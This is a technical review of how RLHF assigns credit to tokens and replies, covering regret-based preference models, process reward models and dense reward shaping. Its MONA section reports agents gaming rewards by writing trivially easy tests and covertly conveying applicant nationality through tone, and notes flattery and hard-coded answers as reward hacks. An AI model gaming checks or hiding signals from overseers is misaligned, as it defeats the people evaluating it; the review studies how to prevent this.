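The bandit view would gain most if, as answers grew longer, value-free training kept up at equal compute even with methods that use nearly exact prefix values. VinePPO's results so far count against that. The token-level view would gain most from a value model that takes little compute, reliably ranks next steps, and keeps its advantage in large batches. Tasks where a model calls tools are harder for the bandit view because new information arrives between tokens. Zhang notes that a response-level target can then favour lucky tool results that the policy cannot bring about.

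Much of this evidence comes from tasks with checkable answers, and there is less evidence from human preferences. In *DPO Meets PPO*, Zhong, Shan and colleagues (2024) gave PPO a reward at every token, taken from a DPO model's log-ratios. This version beat ordinary PPO by 7.5 points on AlpacaEval 2, a chat benchmark, and matched it with an eighth of the data. But the log-ratios don't have to add up to the reward model's score, so the experiment changed what the reward measured as well as when it was given. A cleaner test would apply VinePPO's sampling to ordinary chat, keep the reward model fixed, and have people compare the results with RLOO's at the same amount of compute.

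## The view that human feedback is already a judgement of long-run value

The logits view and the bandit view both treat a human verdict as a reward that arrives when the text ends. A third view holds that people already judge an action by what they expect it to lead to. For example, someone teaching a dog to fetch will praise it for running towards the ball. Running there achieves nothing in itself, but the trainer can see that it helps the dog fetch the ball. The praise is closer to a Q-value or an advantage than to a reward, so an algorithm that adds up future praise may count the same benefit more than once.

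For a language model, "Q-value" therefore has two meanings. The Q-value of a token is the expected rating of the finished text, while the Q-value of a whole text is the expected long-run benefit of sending it, including the effects of whatever the reader does next.

### Trainers who look ahead

This view developed in research on agents that learn from the feedback of a person watching them. *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009) introduced TAMER, in which a trainer signals approval or disapproval of what an agent has just done. Ordinary reinforcement learning has to work out which of many earlier actions led to a delayed reward. Knox and Stone argue that an attentive trainer has already solved this problem, by considering an action's long-term effects and responding within moments.

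TAMER therefore uses supervised learning to fit a function $\hat H(s,a)$ to the trainer's responses. The agent takes the action with the highest $\hat H(s,a)$ and ignores later feedback, which is equivalent to using a discount factor of zero ($\gamma=0$). A Q-function with this discount factor includes no later reward, so $\hat H$ is both a reward function and a Q-function.

Knox and Stone (2014), in *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, tested what happens when an agent adds up future feedback. Trainers tend to give more praise than criticism. If a trainer gives one point for each step towards a goal and nothing for a step back, an agent can earn a point every two moves forever by stepping back and forth, but it stops earning points once it reaches the goal. Knox and Stone call such a loop a positive circuit. In a maze of 30 squares, 86.6% of trainers created one, and performance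 collapsed as $\gamma$ approached 1.

Agents could also learn well without ignoring the future. They did so even at $\gamma=0.99$ when reaching the goal sent them back to the start and later feedback still counted. Such an agent can also learn where the goal is and find a new route if the old one is blocked, whereas at $\gamma=0$ the trainer can teach only which steps to take.

### Feedback that depends on the learner

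TAMER gives each action in each state a single score, although Knox and Stone suspected that trainers raise their standards as an agent improves. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) tested whether feedback depends on the learner's habits. They asked online workers to train a virtual dog to reach a yellow square quickly without crossing green ones. In the first two rounds, each dog either crossed the green squares, took a detour around them, or took the shortest permitted path. In the third round, every dog took the detour. On a scale from −50 to 50, feedback on the first step of that round averaged 9.8 for dogs that had crossed the green squares, −18.3 for dogs that had already taken the detour, and −10.8 for dogs that had taken the shortest permitted path.

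MacGlashan and colleagues conclude that feedback is best modelled as the advantage of the action under the learner's current policy, $A^{\pi}(s,a)$. Their algorithm, COACH, puts the trainer's number $f$ where the policy gradient needs an advantage:

$$\Delta\theta=\alpha\,f\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)$$

where $\alpha$ is the step size. The trainer does the job of PPO's value network. An action's advantage shrinks to zero as the learner comes to choose it every time, which would explain why trainers give less feedback as training goes on (though they may just be tired). *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (2021) proves that a version of COACH converges if the feedback equals this advantage exactly.

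The dog experiment shows that people judge an action against what they have seen before, but the results fit the advantage model only loosely. If a dog always takes the detour, taking it again has an advantage of zero, yet people gave the most negative feedback in this condition.

TAMER and COACH also differ in which policy they assume will act after the action being judged. MacGlashan and colleagues read TAMER's feedback as examples of optimal Q-values. In the A/B prompt, a trainer who reported optimal Q-values would steer the model to B, while one who reported advantages under the current policy, as COACH assumes, would steer it to A.

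### Partial return and regret

RLHF relies mostly on comparisons instead of scores. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, compare two accounts of how people choose between stretches of behaviour that may stop in the middle of a task. Take a segment $h$ that runs from state $s_0$ to state $s_n$, and write $R(h)$ for the sum of the rewards within it. The usual assumption is the partial-return model:

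$$P(h\succ h')=\sigma\big(R(h)-R(h')\big)$$

The regret model replaces rewards with advantages under the optimal policy, which are zero for the best action in a state and negative for any other:

$$P(h\succ h')=\sigma\Big(\sum_{t\in h}A^*(s_t,a_t)-\sum_{t\in h'}A^*(s'_t,a'_t)\Big)$$

A segment's regret is the negative of its summed advantages. If transitions are deterministic, each advantage is $r(s_t,a_t)+V^*(s_{t+1})-V^*(s_t)$, the intermediate values cancel, and

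$$\sum_{t\in h}A^*(s_t,a_t)=R(h)+V^*(s_n)-V^*(s_0)$$

The regret model assumes that people also consider how much better or worse the position has become. Suppose a walker loses one point for every move until it reaches a goal. One walker moves two squares towards the goal and another moves two squares away. Both have a partial return of −2, so the partial-return model predicts an even split. The first walker's regret is 0 and the second's is 4, so the regret model predicts that people will prefer the first walker 98% of the time.

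The two models also handle luck differently. Buying a winning lottery ticket is a good action under partial return, but under regret it is as bad as buying a losing one.

Knox and colleagues collected 1,812 preferences from 50 online workers, who watched pairs of short clips of a delivery van on a 10-by-10 grid. The regret model predicted the choices with an average loss of 0.57, compared with 0.62 for partial return and 0.69 for guessing. Even among pairs with the same difference in partial return, workers tended to favour the clip that improved the van's position more. Both models led to near-optimal policies with plenty of data, but the regret model did so more often with small samples.

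The workers had practised driving the van and knew what every outcome was worth in dollars. Knox and colleagues also removed people who scored poorly on a comprehension test. Someone reading half an essay has much less information for judging how it will turn out, so the result may not hold for text.

A theoretical argument also favours the regret model. Adding a constant to every reward raises the partial returns of two equally long segments by the same amount, so the predicted choices don't change. But the constant can change the best policy. If each step towards a goal earns +1 instead of −1, the best policy is never to arrive. Comparisons that follow the regret model can distinguish these cases, unlike those that follow the partial-return model.

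### Mistaking an advantage for a reward

If people choose by regret but developers assume they choose by partial return, the function the developers fit is an estimate of the optimal advantage. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2024) works out the consequences of then using that estimate as a reward.

With an exact advantage function, the mistake is harmless. The best action in every state earns 0 and every other action earns less, so always taking the best action gives the highest possible total, 0, from any state and for any discount factor. In reward-shaping terms, the advantage is the true reward shaped with the optimal value function as its potential. The reinforcement learning step is then unnecessary, because an agent can pick the action with the highest advantage.

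Comparisons between equally long segments leave a constant undetermined in the estimated advantage, which can cause trouble. If the estimates are all 0.5 too high, a loop of good actions has a positive total, and an agent that maximises the sum will repeat it forever. This is the positive circuit again, but without any bias in the trainer. If the estimates are too low, the agent will end the task as soon as possible, even if it ends badly.

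Knox and colleagues tested this in small, randomly generated gridworlds with simulated preferences. They extended segments that ended early with extra steps worth zero, which gave the fitting procedure a fixed point of reference. This greatly improved the policies that treated the estimate as a reward. Policies that took the action with the highest estimate didn't need the extra steps. Over 1,080 runs, they could predict well which approach would do better from whether the most rewarding loop had a positive or negative total.

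Knox and colleagues suggest that the harmless case may explain why algorithms that assume the wrong model of preference work so well. But the simulated choices all followed the regret model, so these experiments show what would happen if people chose that way without testing whether they do.

### Two levels in one conversation

Knox and colleagues then apply this result to chatbots. Each reply is one action, and the user's answer helps determine the next state.

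| | Token within a text | Text within the world |
| --- | --- | --- |
| State | The prefix | The conversation or task so far |
| Action | The next token | The whole reply |
| What follows | The prefix grows by that token | The user answers or a tool returns a result |
| Q-value | Expected verdict on the finished reply | Expected long-run benefit of sending the reply |
| Usual discount factor in RLHF | 1 | 0 |

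The last row explains an apparent conflict between two values of $\gamma$. Classic RLHF uses $\gamma=1$ from one token to the next but $\gamma=0$ from one reply to the next, because training maximises each reply's score without counting the scores of later replies.

According to Knox and colleagues, the developers of InstructGPT, ChatGPT and Llama 2 gave no reason for setting the discount factor to zero. Rewards normally accumulate over a task, and a conversation is a task with many steps. The preference data can't justify the choice either, because a segment with one reply contains only one reward, so the partial-return model predicts the same choices for every discount factor.

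Under the regret model, the score that developers learn is an advantage, which already accounts for the rest of the conversation. Choosing the reply with the highest score is then correct, and no discount factor is necessary. Write $r(x,y)$ for the score of reply $y$ after conversation $x$, and mark the two levels with subscripts. The regret reading is

$$r(x,y)\approx A^*_{\text{world}}(x,y),\qquad Q^{\pi}_{\text{text}}(s,a)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[r(x,y)\mid s,a\big]$$

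The score for a reply is both the return for its tokens and an advantage for the reply as a whole. PPO can still estimate token values within each reply, and supporters of the bandit view can still leave those estimates out.

Suppose an immediate answer is worth 1.0 to a user and later replies add 0.2, while a clarifying question is worth nothing but makes the next reply worth 1.5. Raters who judge only the current reply prefer the answer with probability 0.73. Raters who judge long-run value prefer the question with probability 0.57. If the raters' scores are already long-run values and a developer adds them up across successive replies, the question's lead grows from 0.3 to 1.6, because the sum counts the later reply twice.

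Both readings justify the same algorithm, so the success of chatbots is not evidence for either. They lead to different methods once raters compare stretches of several turns, or once a developer wants later replies to count. The reward model's arbitrary zero point then matters, because if typical replies score above zero, a model trained on the sum of its scores can raise its total by prolonging the conversation.

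For two finished texts from the same prompt, the partial-return and regret models coincide. Both texts start from $V^*(x)$, and the value after the end is zero, so with deterministic transitions

$$\big[r(x,y)-V^*(x)\big]-\big[r(x,y')-V^*(x)\big]=r(x,y)-r(x,y')$$

Which model a developer assumes makes no difference when people compare two summaries of a Reddit post. It does matter for a chatbot's reply, because the reply ends the text but not the conversation. It also matters for unfinished texts and for agents whose actions have uncertain results.

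### Comparing unfinished texts

Contrastive preference learning (Hejna et al., 2023) uses the regret model to train a policy directly. With a reference policy, DPO's per-token log-ratio replaces the advantage in the regret formula, so the method is the same as DPO for finished replies to one prompt. But it also applies to fragments, where the partial-return model would leave the unknown values of the two stopping points in the formula. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) notes that the method avoids re-modelling optimal values each time the reward estimate changes, but that partial return remains appealing because it is simpler and better studied.

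The regret model assumes that people imagine the best possible continuation. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) assumes only that people add some anticipated value $V(s_n)$ to the rewards they have seen. If $V$ is zero everywhere, this second model reduces to partial return, so a learner using it can still recover the right preferences from people who don't look ahead.

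If raters preferred the immediate answer because they considered nothing beyond it, a learner that assumes regret would treat their choice as an advantage and never ask the clarifying question. The opposite mistake is to treat anticipated value as a reward, which leads an agent to pursue means as if they were ends. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) models people's choices with Marklund and Van Roy's formula.

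In *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (Kim, Cho and colleagues, 2026), the imagined continuation comes from $\mu$, the policy that wrote the response. The regret of a step $o$ after prefix $s$ is

$$V^{\pi^*}(s)-Q^{\mu}(s,o)=-\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(o\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(o\mid s)}+\beta\,D(\mu\,\|\,\pi^*;s,o)$$

where $V$ and $Q$ are soft values and $D$ adds up the expected KL divergence between $\mu$ and the best policy over the rest of the response. The first term contains DPO's log-ratio. The second is the expected loss from letting $\mu$ finish the text.

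With this definition, the equivalence for finished texts no longer holds. Adding up the regrets leaves a term $V^{\pi^*}(s)-V^{\mu}(s)$ for every intermediate prefix. Two texts that end equally well can therefore get different scores if one passed through prefixes from which its writer would usually have gone wrong.

Kim and colleagues trained small Qwen3 models on about 16,000 synthetic preference pairs. With the 1.7-billion-parameter model, their method, RePO, won 36.6% of length-adjusted comparisons on AlpacaEval 2, against 23.9% for DPO. But KTO, which learns from accept-or-reject labels and assumes that people weigh losses more heavily than gains, reached 34.7%. On Arena-Hard, another chat benchmark, KTO beat RePO by 30.4% to 27.1% with the smaller model and by 63.9% to 60.1% with the four-billion-parameter model. RePO's gains over DPO are large, but KTO's results suggest that regret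 isn't necessary to obtain them.

In another experiment, Kim and colleagues cut the last 16 to 80 tokens from correct solutions to mathematics problems and labelled each shortened copy as worse than the original. With 30,000 such pairs, the smaller DPO model improved from 72.6% to 77.7% on GSM8K, while RePO stayed at about 80%. They conclude that training on these pairs adds a bias against solutions that might still go wrong, and that RePO already has this bias. In the 2022 regret model, by contrast, a perfect beginning and a perfect complete solution both have zero regret. No person rated the shortened solutions, so the experiment is better evidence about training objectives than about how people judge unfinished work.

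### Training on an overseer's forecast

Developers can also ask for long-run judgments deliberately. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, do this to prevent reward hacking, in which an agent earns high reward in a way its designers didn't want. An agent that learns from outcomes can discover plans over many steps that nobody overseeing it understands. MONA, short for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval, trains the agent to choose

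$$\pi(s)=\arg\max_a\big[r^{I}(s,a)+r^{A}(s,a)\big]$$

where $r^{I}$ is the immediate reward and $r^{A}$ is an overseer's forecast of how much the action helps with the rest of the task. Later rewards don't count, so foresight has to come from the overseer. The actions here are steps in the world, and one of them can be a whole document. Training still has to deal with the tokens inside it.

In one experiment, Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote test cases for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Another model scored the tests for correctness, but not for how well they covered the problem. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent learned to write correct but very easy tests, which its later code could pass without solving the problem. Under MONA, the test-writing step received no reward when the later code passed. The agent then earned less measured reward but wrote code that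 did better on separate, high-quality tests.

In another experiment, the agent rewrote each loan application without the applicant's nationality, then made a decision from the rewritten version. In this artificial dataset, nationality always predicted the correct decision, while cash flow did so only 70% of the time. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent learned to convey nationality through tone, describing the same finances more doubtfully when the applicant was English than when the applicant was Welsh. The agent trained with MONA made decisions that didn't depend on nationality.

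When Farquhar and colleagues replaced the overseer's long-run forecast with a measured result, the agent again learned to convey nationality. They had a frozen model make the loan decision and scored the rewritten application by that model's success. Measured results made VinePPO's credit assignment more accurate, but here they restored the incentive that MONA was meant to remove.

MONA doesn't prevent reward hacks that take a single step, such as flattering a user or writing code that hard-codes the expected answers. The agent can still gain by making a bad action look promising to the overseer. It is also unlikely to learn good plans that the overseer can't recognise. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of move 37 in AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol, which looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. In 2025 they advised against using MONA on the systems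 that existed then, whose risks they considered limited, and proposed it for future agents whose plans people can't reliably evaluate.

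## Whether a verdict on a finished text can be divided among its tokens

In 2020 the blogger nostalgebraist criticised the way OpenAI had trained its summarising models. If a summary calls Paris the capital of Canada, the rater objects to one token, but RLHF records only a preference between whole summaries. Reinforcement learning then has to infer which token was at fault. Nostalgebraist thought this was wastefully indirect, since people could mark the bad token and training could lower its probability at that point in the text.

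The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah replied that the proposal resembles OpenAI's method with a horizon of one. The horizon is the number of steps over which training has to assign credit, which is the whole summary for OpenAI and a single token for nostalgebraist. A developer would still need a way to turn people's marks into probabilities. Nostalgebraist answered that shortening the horizon alone would not help, because if the only reward comes at the end, a horizon of one trains only the last token. Shah agreed. A shorter horizon therefore needs judgments at earlier points in the text, and the proposal depends on whether people can give them.

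A bad verdict is easiest to trace to particular tokens when the text makes an error like naming the wrong capital city. A summary that leaves out the main point of a post may not contain a wrong word. An essay can be one-sided although every sentence in it is true, and an answer can be too long without any particular word being at fault. If an email gives the meeting day as Tuesday and later as Wednesday, changing either word would remove the contradiction.

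Q-values assign faults such as a missing point to particular tokens, but often not to the ones a reader would mark. If the model would probably have added the point had it kept writing, the token that ended the text has the negative advantage.

### One verdict, many divisions

Suppose the policy names the meeting day twice, choosing Tuesday or Wednesday with equal probability each time, and the second day is the last word. A rater accepts the email exactly when the days match. In one accepted email both are Tuesday. Here are five ways to divide the verdict of 1 (the attention weights are invented):

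| Rule | Prompt | First day | Second day | Assumption |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reward on arrival | 0 | 0 | 1 | Credit belongs to the token that ends the text |
| Equal shares | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | All tokens matter equally |
| Attention | 0 | 0.7 | 0.3 | The reward model attends to what matters |
| Change in value | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | Credit follows the order of writing |
| Shapley values | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | Credit is an average over all orders |

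Fixing either day first leaves the chance of acceptance at 0.5, and fixing the other then raises it to 1. Shapley values, which come from game theory, give each day half of this increase because each comes last in half of the possible orders.

More verdicts would make the numbers within a row more accurate, but they couldn't show which row to use. As with reward shaping, every row keeps the same total, so the optimal policy doesn't change. Shares picked at random with the same total would also leave it unchanged, so a proof that a method preserves the optimal policy is no evidence that it credits the right tokens.

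Crediting each token with the change in value is useful in reinforcement learning because exact advantages reduce noise, but the credit depends on the policy. If the policy learned to repeat the first day 90% of the time, the second day would receive only 0.1 in a matching email and −0.9 in a contradictory one.

### A good start or a likely finish

A prefix's value reflects both whether the text so far is good and whether this policy will finish it well, without separating the two. Suppose a model writes that 7 × 8 = 54 but notices the mistake and reaches the right answer 95% of the time. The value after the mistake is 0.95. If the same model writes a sound opening to a hard proof but goes wrong later 95% of the time, the value of that opening is 0.05. Training a policy requires this value, since the aim is an acceptable finished text, but finding where an argument went wrong requires judging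 whether the text so far is sound, regardless of how the policy would finish it.

In research on mathematical reasoning, a process reward model scores each step of a solution instead of only the final answer, but papers differ on what the score measures. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) defines the quality of a step as the probability that the final answer will be correct, given the solution so far. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) uses "process reward model" for a model that scores whether the step itself is correct, and notes that other papers use the term for a value function.

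In *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026), the label belongs to the whole prefix $\tau_{:t}$, with 1 for a prefix that contains an error and 0 for one that doesn't. The label can only go up:

$$y(\tau_{:t+1})\ge y(\tau_{:t})$$

A value has no such ratchet, and it recovers as soon as the model repairs its mistake.

### Step labels from continuations, judges and people

Paying people to check every step is expensive, so many developers label steps by sampling. *Simultaneous Multi-objective Alignment Across Verifiable and Non-verifiable Rewards* (Shen, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a widely used method called Math-Shepherd, in which a model completes the solution several times from each step. The step counts as correct if at least one completion reaches the right answer.

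This rule turns a value into a correctness label by checking whether any sampled completion is right, so the label depends on the number of samples. If a model succeeds from some prefix 10% of the time, at least one of eight completions will be right with probability $1-0.9^8\approx0.57$. The last step in that prefix will therefore be labeled correct 57% of the time and wrong 43% of the time, whether or not the step is sound.

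OmegaPRM, another method that *An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model* (2025) describes, saves computation by using binary search to find the first error. The search relies on every step after that error also failing the test, which is true of correctness labels but may not be true of success rates.

In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) compared sources of labels by training the same seven-billion-parameter model on four datasets. These were Math-Shepherd's public data, a larger set they labelled using eight continuations per step, the solutions in that larger set labelled instead by a 72-billion-parameter judge model, and PRM800K, which has human labels.

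In one test, ProcessBench, the task is to find the first wrong step in a solution. Its F1 score combines accuracy on flawed solutions with accuracy on flawless ones. In the other test, the process reward model picked the best of eight solutions to each problem, and its pick was scored only on the final answer.

| Step labels | Training examples | First error (F1) | Best of eight (% correct) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
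| Continuations (Math-Shepherd) | 440,000 | 28.9 | 64.3 |
| Continuations (new data) | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9 |
| Judge model (same new data) | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3 |
| People | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9 |

Human labels gave the best results at finding errors, with the least data. Excluding Math-Shepherd's data, the ranking reverses when the task is to pick a solution with the right answer. This makes sense if continuation labels measure a value, because a value predicts the final answer. But the differences are only about a point, and none of the four models beat a majority vote among the eight answers, which scored 66.2%. The comparison between continuations and the judge model is the best controlled, since both labelled the same solutions.

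The two quantities differ most clearly in solutions that reach the right answer through a wrong step. The model trained on human labels found the error in 38.2% of these solutions, averaged over four sets of problems, while the model trained on Math-Shepherd's data found it in 3.8%.

The difference also affects how to combine the scores. If each score is the probability that a step is correct, multiplying them gives a sensible overall score. If each is the probability of eventual success, the product counts the same risk repeatedly. Five steps with values of 0.9 multiply to 0.59, although the last prefix still has a 90% chance of success. Zhang and colleagues found that the last score worked best for models trained on continuations, while the product or the minimum worked best for the others.

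To fix this, they kept only solutions where the continuations and the judge model agreed on where the error was. This left about 40% of the data, and a model trained on it found errors about as well as one trained on all the judge's labels. A model of the same size trained on a larger filtered set scored 73.5 on ProcessBench and 67.6% at picking solutions. After filtering, yes-or-no labels worked much better than the fraction of successful completions, perhaps because a correct step got a lower fraction whenever the model went wrong later.

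None of this counts against values as a training signal. VinePPO got its gains from the same kind of sampled continuations.

### Reward models on unfinished text

Answers to general questions often have no clear steps, and for these Shen and colleagues score partial answers with a reward model trained on complete ones. Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Critical Look At Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation*, prove that such scores can be arbitrary, because the Bradley-Terry loss on finished texts doesn't constrain the scores of unfinished ones. A reward model could score every unfinished text 0 and every finished text correctly, and still minimize the loss. Steering a language model by those scores would affect only its choice of the last token.

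Their solution is to cut both responses in a preference pair to the same length and train on the fragments, letting each fragment inherit the verdict on its full text. With unlimited data, the scores then satisfy

$$\sigma\big(r(x,y_{1:i})-r(x,y'_{1:j})\big)=P_{\text{data}}\big(y\succ y'\mid y_{1:i},\,y'_{1:j}\big)$$

so they predict which full text will win, given the two beginnings. This is another forecast, and the policy that it assumes is whoever wrote the texts in the dataset.

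Rashid and colleagues used these scores to steer GPT2-large on Reddit summaries. Over 100 samples, the summaries averaged 2.36 on a separate reward model, compared with 1.57 for steering by a reward model trained on full texts and 2.41 for PPO. On dialogue with Llama 2 7B, their method was only slightly ahead of steering by the full-text reward model (−0.88 against −0.97), and picking the best of ten complete replies scored much higher, at 0.17. In a 2025 follow-up, they instead give a prefix the score of its best possible completion, which is the prefix's optimal value.

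The proof shows that scores can be arbitrary, and Nikulkov (2026), in *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, tested whether they are in practice by giving reward models only the first half of each response in a pair. Standard reward models built on seven base models picked the preferred response 48% to 60% of the time (guessing would get 50%). With the full responses, they were right 84% to 94% of the time.

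Nikulkov then added two terms to the loss. One pulls the output at every token towards the final score, and the other pulls it towards the output at the next token. These are the usual ways to train a value function. Accuracy on half-responses rose to 88.9% for the largest model but only to 57.6% for one of the smallest, and accuracy on full responses hardly changed.

Without the extra terms, models trained with a DPO-style loss scored 74% to 80% on half-responses, though they did worse than standard reward models on full responses. The half-response scores give some support to the view that DPO's log-ratios contain information about unfinished text.

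Nikulkov says that the retrained output is an expected outcome, "not intrinsic prefix quality". In one example, a response lists the first ten Fibonacci numbers but has 10 where 8 should be. The score drops sharply at the error and then partly recovers as the later numbers turn out right, whereas a correctness label for the prefix would have stayed at "wrong".

### Sharing out the final score

Another approach keeps the reward model's verdict on the finished text and divides it afterwards. Chan, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, use the reward model's attention weights, which set how much each token feeds into the final computation. With $\alpha_t$ for the weight on token $t$, scaled to add up to 1, and $w$ for a setting between 0 and 1, the reward is

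$$\hat r_t=w\,\alpha_t\,r(x,y)+(1-w)\,r(x,y)\,\mathbb{1}[t=T]$$

Scoring the text already produces the weights, so the method adds almost no computation. Chan and colleagues report faster and more stable training, and prove, by expressing the change as potential-based shaping, that the optimal policy stays the same.

The proof works directly if the policy can finish each prefix in only one way. When the policy samples, an early token's share depends on tokens not yet generated. PPO credits a token only with rewards from that point on, so it leaves out the token's effect on earlier tokens' shares. In the email example with $w=1$, PPO would count only 0.3 of the effect of the word for the second day, which decided the verdict.

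Attention weights are also never negative, so every token gets a reward with the same sign as the final score. If a summary scores well despite naming the wrong capital, the wrong word gets a positive reward, and a large one if the reward model attends to it.

Koo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Explainable Dense Reward Shapes via Bayesian Optimization*, doubt that attention explains a model's output. They instead use SHAP and LIME, which hide parts of the input and measure how the score changes (SHAP approximates Shapley values). These measurements can be negative, but they apply a softmax before dividing the reward, so every share is positive again.

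Their results don't consistently favour one division. On Anthropic's helpfulness data, PPO with a single final reward won 48.7% of length-adjusted comparisons with the starting model. Dividing the reward by attention raised this to 51.4%, by SHAP to 54.0% and by LIME to 54.4%. On UltraFeedback, attention did best at 61.4%, while SHAP's 53.8% was below the single reward's 57.6%. In the best cases, mixtures with tuned weights did better still. Any of these divisions may make learning easier without identifying the tokens that were at fault. Chan and colleagues abbreviate attention-based credit as ABC, and a baseline that Nikulkov labels ABC scored 24.7 on ProcessBench, compared with 44.9 for Nikulkov's own model.

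### Probabilities as token credit

DPO divides the verdict among tokens through their log-ratios, which all have the same weight in the total. Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Bridging the Reward-Generation Gap in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, argue that this neglects the opening of a response, where the model is least certain and a mistake can affect everything that follows. In a long response, hundreds of later tokens can outweigh the first few. They use the term "reward-generation gap" for the mismatch between what the loss rewards and what matters during generation.

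To measure how early the quality of a response is decided, researchers took 1,000 preference pairs from UltraFeedback, cut the responses at various points, and had two language models finish them. They measured the value of each opening by scoring its completions with a reward model. Completions of the preferred response's opening scored higher even when the cut came very early, and the gap grew with the length of the opening before levelling off.

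Xiao and colleagues' method, POET, cuts the longer response in each pair to the length of the shorter one before training. They prove that comparing equal-length openings gives the same optimal policy as comparing full texts, provided that the comparison includes the value of each stopping point. POET leaves that value out. They argue that the two stopping points hardly differ in value because the difference levels off, but levelling off doesn't mean that the difference is close to zero.

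POET raised DPO's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 12.9% to 24.7% with Mistral 7B. With a Llama 3 model that already followed instructions well, the adjusted rate rose from 65.9% to 70.4%, but the unadjusted rate fell from 63.3% to 58.2%, and the win rate on Arena-Hard fell from 36.3% to 29.1%. The Llama model's answers also became about a fifth shorter. POET trains on responses cut to equal length, so part of the gain may come from a weaker preference for long answers.

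Newer methods get token scores by giving the model a hint. In on-policy self-distillation, the model writes a solution, and a copy that has also read a reference answer or a critique recomputes the probability of each token. Tokens that become more likely earn credit. Nguyen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Privileged Likelihood is not Automatically Value*, explain when this should work. Let $q_1(a\mid s)$ be the frequency of token $a$ after prefix $s$ among texts that succeed, and $q_0(a\mid s)$ its frequency among texts that fail. By Bayes' rule,

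$$\log\frac{q_1(a\mid s)}{q_0(a\mid s)}=\operatorname{logit}Q^{\pi}(s,a)-\operatorname{logit}V^{\pi}(s),\qquad \operatorname{logit}p=\log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

In the A/B example, token A begins 64% of accepted texts and 33% of rejected ones. The log of the ratio between these percentages is 0.65, which equals logit 0.7 minus logit 0.55. Ranking tokens by this score ranks them by Q-value. But a model given a helpful or unhelpful hint may not write like the accepted or rejected texts, so a score computed from its probabilities isn't guaranteed to give the same ranking.

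Nguyen and colleagues tested whether a solution's average token score separates right answers from wrong ones. They measured this with the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct solution scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. For gpt-oss-20b on AIME 2025 problems, with a judge model writing one helpful and one misleading explanation, the AUC was 0.505, no better than chance. Scoring each solution with feedback written about a different solution didn't reliably help.

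Training on the scores greatly reduced accuracy. Five ways of using them gave accuracies between 24.2% and 33.9%, while GRPO with only the final reward reached 64.2%. The 10% of tokens the model was most uncertain about received 57% to 71% of the total credit, counting both positive and negative credit.

The same kind of score worked on biology questions. With Qwen3-8B and the correct answer as the hint, the AUC was between 0.81 and 0.92, and training improved accuracy on held-out questions by 27% to 28%. The two settings differ in model, subject, hint and training method, so the comparison can't show which difference mattered.

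Nguyen and colleagues call the AUC check necessary but not sufficient. A score could rank the tokens correctly at every prefix and still fail, because an offset that varies from prefix to prefix would distort the average. But the check takes little compute, and in both settings its results matched what happened in training.

### Asking people to mark the text

Two studies collected the kind of feedback that nostalgebraist had in mind and compared it with verdicts on whole texts. In *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023) asked workers to mark errors in answers about a paragraph long. The workers marked the specific spans that were irrelevant, repetitive, false or unverifiable, but they could mark missing information only for the answer as a whole. The same group of workers also compared pairs of answers. Each task took about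 six minutes per question.

Workers seldom agreed on exactly where an error began and ended, but they agreed reasonably well on whether a sentence contained a factual error, and better on that than on which answer they preferred. PPO with a separate reward model for each type of error beat preference-based RLHF on all three types, in both human and automatic evaluation. Those reward models were trained on the type of each error as well as its location, so the gain isn't due to location alone.

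A smaller experiment in the same paper isolates the effect of dividing a reward. Wu and colleagues trained GPT-2 to avoid toxic text, using an automatic toxicity score. In one version, the model received a single reward based on the score of the finished text. In the other, it received a reward after each sentence, equal to the fall in the score. These sentence rewards add up to the final reward, apart from a constant. Toxicity fell from 0.192 to 0.130 with the single reward and to 0.081 with the divided one, which also produced more fluent text. Toxicity suits this treatment because an offensive sentence is offensive wherever it appears. The outputs were also short, at most 48 tokens.

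CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, had four annotators choose between two long answers by Llama 3.1 8B and mark what they liked and disliked. Marking increased the time per pair by only 9%, from 419 seconds to 455. The annotators agreed moderately on which answer was better (a kappa of 0.47, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement) and hardly at all on exact spans. CH-Wang and colleagues point out that two people who mark different faults may each accept the other's marks, since nobody had to mark everything.

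The model then rewrote its answers one disliked span at a time, and each rewrite became a preference pair with the version before it. In 263 human comparisons of the trained models, this approach earned an Elo rating of 1634, against 1465 for training on the annotators' choices between answers. (Elo comes from chess, and a gap of that size means winning about 73% of the time.)

The gain probably comes more from having better texts to learn from than from knowing which words were bad. Training on just the original and the final rewrite scored 1612. When CH-Wang and colleagues cut the step-by-step pairs to the same number, training on them scored 1620, a difference well within the margin of error. Training on the step-by-step pairs with ordinary DPO sometimes made the model collapse. CH-Wang and colleagues suspect that some half-revised answers are worse than the originals, because fixing one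 passage can leave the text inconsistent in style or aim.

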